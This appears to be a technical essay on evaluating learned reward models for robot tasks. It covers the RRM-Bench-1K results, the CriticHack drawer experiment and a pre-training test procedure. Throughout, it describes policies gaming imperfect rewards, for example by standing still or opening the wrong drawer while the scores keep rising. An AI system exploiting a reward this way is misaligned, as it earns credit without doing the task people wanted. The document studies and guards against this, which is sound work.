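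A model that reads the instruction can still confuse progress with familiarity if its training labels mix the two. An easy way to label a demonstration is to give frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames a progress of $t/T$. This is reasonable for successful demonstrations, but the label rises with every frame, whether or not the robot has advanced the task. A robot making wiping motions with an empty gripper may look much like one halfway through wiping.

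Some designers add artificial failures to the training data. ReWiND includes demonstrations played backwards, which should receive low scores. But real failures can look different. A dropped cup falls and rolls, unlike the cup in a reversed video of someone picking it up. Training on demonstrations that are cut short teaches the model to give less credit for unfinished work, but not to penalize placing a cup on the wrong shelf.

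### RRM-Bench-1K

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 real-robot videos. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, and were filmed with up to three cameras.

Annotators marked each completion, failed attempt and loss, and a set of rules turned these marks into a score for the state of the task over time. In one video, a robot puts a book on a shelf and later sweeps the shelf off the table. The task-state score then falls to zero, but a record of completed actions still gives the robot a quarter of the credit.

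The benchmark concentrates on four situations in which appearances and achievement differ:

- The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as sweeping a rag across a table and leaving the stain.
- It handles the wrong object or puts an object in the wrong place.
- It achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera doesn't show what decides the outcome.

In the first three cases, an execution that earns credit should score higher than one that only looks similar. Only the order of the scores matters, so the benchmark can compare evaluators that use different scales. In the last case, an evaluator should ideally report that it can't judge.

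The strongest evaluators were good at comparing whole executions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose model, gave its highest final score to the most complete execution in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept the tenth of executions that Robometer, a specialised reward model, scored highest, all were full successes. In a random selection, 47 per cent would have been full successes.

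Tracking progress during an execution was much harder. Of 17,381 one-second steps on which the task state changed, 1,702 were falls. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best F1 score for falls from one camera, 0.366. This score combines the share of predicted falls that were real, 74 per cent, with the share of real falls that the model found, only 24 per cent.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Ranking of whole executions | F1 for falls |
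|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |

The ranking column is 1 if final scores put executions of the same task in exactly the right order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. RoboReward follows the order of frames well but rarely detects a setback. VLAC-Cut detects falls better than the other specialised models, but it gives half of the failed executions in the first two situations a final score at least as high as the median for completed ones. Flora-Rewarder does this for 3 per cent of them and GPT-6.1 Sol for 6 per cent.

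The cause of a setback also affects how often it is detected. The general-purpose models predicted a fall much more often than usual after drops and failed releases, but barely more often after wrong placements, which look like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination. An expert-state predictor might well have the same difficulty. A drop should be unfamiliar because no expert in the recordings dropped the object, but the wrong basket may look almost the same as the right one.

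Robometer found 55 per cent of the falls in which the robot lost something it had already achieved. This is encouraging, but there were only 66 such falls, from seven executions.

Hiding the decisive view made 24 of 26 evaluators worse, and none could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. On 22 videos that showed nothing relevant to the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress on 55 to 99 per cent of steps when comparing pairs of images. More cameras helped some evaluators. On a subset of the videos, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared pairs with three views instead of one.

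These tests show which decisions a score can be used for. To choose the best of several recordings, the score only has to rank the finished recordings correctly. A correct final ranking isn't enough to train an agent that learns from rewards at every step, because the agent can exploit any step where the score doesn't match progress on the task.

### Behaviour that people reject

Reward models can also fail to account for how a robot does a task. In *Position* (2026), Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested whether three reward models ranked pairs of robot attempts in the same order as human evaluators. The videos of these attempts came from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run robot policies, score the attempts and explain which one they prefer.

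The three models' scores ranked 72 to 77 per cent of pairs of attempts the same way people did when the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere. For tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, the figure was 52 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Each attempt's score was the sum of its rewards over time, so a slow attempt could outscore a fast one by lasting longer. Some of the disagreement may come from this summing rather than from the individual rewards.

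The separate examples of rewards rising during failures are harder to dismiss. In a test on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave increasing rewards. In a RoboArena video, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while two of the models' scores kept rising. Value-order correlation would count a steady rise in either video as a good result.

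Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of recorded failures. They tested this by giving GVL examples of bad behaviour before it scored new videos. Written descriptions of failures helped little. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks. Adding step-by-step rewards for those videos improved accuracy by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use.

One alternative is to measure the reward model's uncertainty and trust the model less where uncertainty is high. Tian and colleagues object that with only successful recordings, it is extremely hard to estimate how often a model will mistake a failure for a success. This objection applies to predictors trained only on experts. Low scores for unfamiliar states may indicate some failures, but the recordings contain no failures to check this against.

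### When success and failure rise together

Training an agent on the reward and measuring its success tests the reward under the optimization it will face in use. But the result also depends on the learning algorithm, the starting policy and the exploration bonus, and a success rate combines very different failures into one number.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward was the probability of success as estimated by Robometer, which stayed frozen during training. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and the share of attempts in which the robot failed at the task but opened the upper drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own measure of task completion, only the success rate clearly rose.

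The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real robot. The table gives percentages of attempts.

| Training reward | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

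Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time. But most failures were attempts that made no progress, and these are easy to recognise. A success outscored an attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about a sixth of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

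The reweighting formula for KL penalties explains why both outcomes became more common. With the starting policy in place of the expert, it multiplies each attempt's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the attempt's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores no higher than success.

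In the starting policy's attempts, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average, the formula would give these percentages:

| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17 | 14 | 69 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 30 | 23 | 47 |
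| $\beta = 0.1$ | 61 | 37 | 2 |

Training turns some attempts that got nowhere into successes and others into confident mistakes, but anyone watching only the success rate would see steady improvement. If the mistakes score highest, harder optimisation eventually lowers the success rate. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted setup, where training settled on the highest-scoring movements and wrong-drawer failures came to dominate.

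The calculation can be used as a check that requires no training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward. The reward fails the check if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. In the drawer task, they could replace any attempt, so the comparison is with the average of all attempts. In a second task, stacking a cube, the robot mostly chose between the right cube and a decoy, so the comparison was with successes. The check gave the right answer in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction was made before training. In one stacking arrangement that the check flagged, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

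The altered images in the table come from a fix that works in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started and renders the images again. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the images show it in its original position. The fix removed the problem without labels, but it requires a simulator that can move the objects and an instruction that names everything the robot is supposed to move.

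The check covers only what the starting policy already does, which is a limitation for resemblance rewards. An agent that stays, advances or steps back at random in the corridor has a probability of about 5 in $10^{15}$ of standing still for 30 steps. Training eventually produces this behaviour, but no realistic sample from the starting policy would include it, so the designer has to add it by hand.

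### A test procedure for an expert-state reward

Several tests require only recordings, so a designer can run them before training an agent. The scores to compare are returns for whole episodes, with the same length, discount factor and gap between frames that training will use. In 30-step corridor episodes, suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.1 per cent both to a step back and to a jump of two cells. The log-likelihood reward then gives these returns:

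| Behaviour | Return | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical demonstration | −12.5 | yes |
| The same demonstration reversed | −39.0 | no |
| Stands at the start | −6.7 | no |
| Walks four cells and stops | −12.2 | no |
| Jumps two cells at a time, then walks the last one | −15.4 | yes |

This reward passes the reversal test easily and fails the others. A reversed demonstration contains the same frames in the opposite order, so it mainly tests whether the score depends on direction. A score that rates each state separately would fail, because it gives both versions the same return. But passing is weak evidence that a score follows the task, since real failures rarely look like successes played backwards. Recording someone opening the cupboard door is a better test, and it also avoids physically impossible motion.

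The stationary agent should stand still at the beginning and at several points along the demonstration, because a reward may favor stopping partway through. This test would probably have exposed VIPER's problem on RLBench at the full frame rate before any agent learned to stay put. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found the same problem in generated video. When they used general-purpose video rewards to train models that generate robot videos, staying still or moving trivially was one of four recurring ways to earn credit without doing the task.

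The most informative comparison is between an unfamiliar success and a familiar-looking failure. A person could close the door with a forearm, then tape over the latch so that it doesn't catch and repeat the usual movement. If the taped door scores higher, the agent gets more reward for failing than for succeeding. Other useful failures are closing the wrong cupboard and shutting the door before opening it again. A task with several steps also needs a recording that skips one, as the counterexamples to ordered matching did.

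VIPER's test on a new pairing of arm and task was easier than this, because it compared expert movement with random movement, which differs in almost every way. The designer needs several recordings of each kind to check that the gap in score between success and failure is larger than the usual variation between successes. The designer should also check that the camera shows the latch, because otherwise no score computed from the images can reliably distinguish success from failure.

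Training on a constant reward shows how much an agent can learn without the expert. The designer trains one agent on the resemblance reward and others on constants, with the same exploration bonus and the same rules for ending episodes. Both a positive and a negative constant are worth trying, since the positive one rewards survival and the negative one rewards finishing early. Suppose reaching the goal ends a corridor episode of at most 30 steps. With a constant reward of −0.5, walking straight to the goal scores −2.5 and standing still scores −15, so the agent learns the task. With the log-likelihood reward, standing still scores higher than walking to the goal, so this reward is worse than a constant that uses no expert data.

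For the last test, the designer runs the current policy from the same set of starting positions at regular intervals throughout training, and records task success with something outside the reward, such as a latch sensor. The designer should also count each important kind of failure separately, along with side effects that occur during successes. Luo and colleagues counted attempts that opened both drawers, which a count of failed attempts would not include. A resemblance return that keeps rising while success falls is a reason to stop training, and so is a growing share of one kind of failure, even if success is still improving.

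These measurements are imprecise when there are few attempts. At a success rate of about 20 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly 3.5 percentage points with 512 attempts and 12 points with 40. A small trial on a real robot could therefore miss a change as large as the one in the simulated drawer task. If the designer uses the results to choose the best saved version of the agent, that version needs to be tested again on new attempts, because the highest of many noisy success rates is probably an overestimate.
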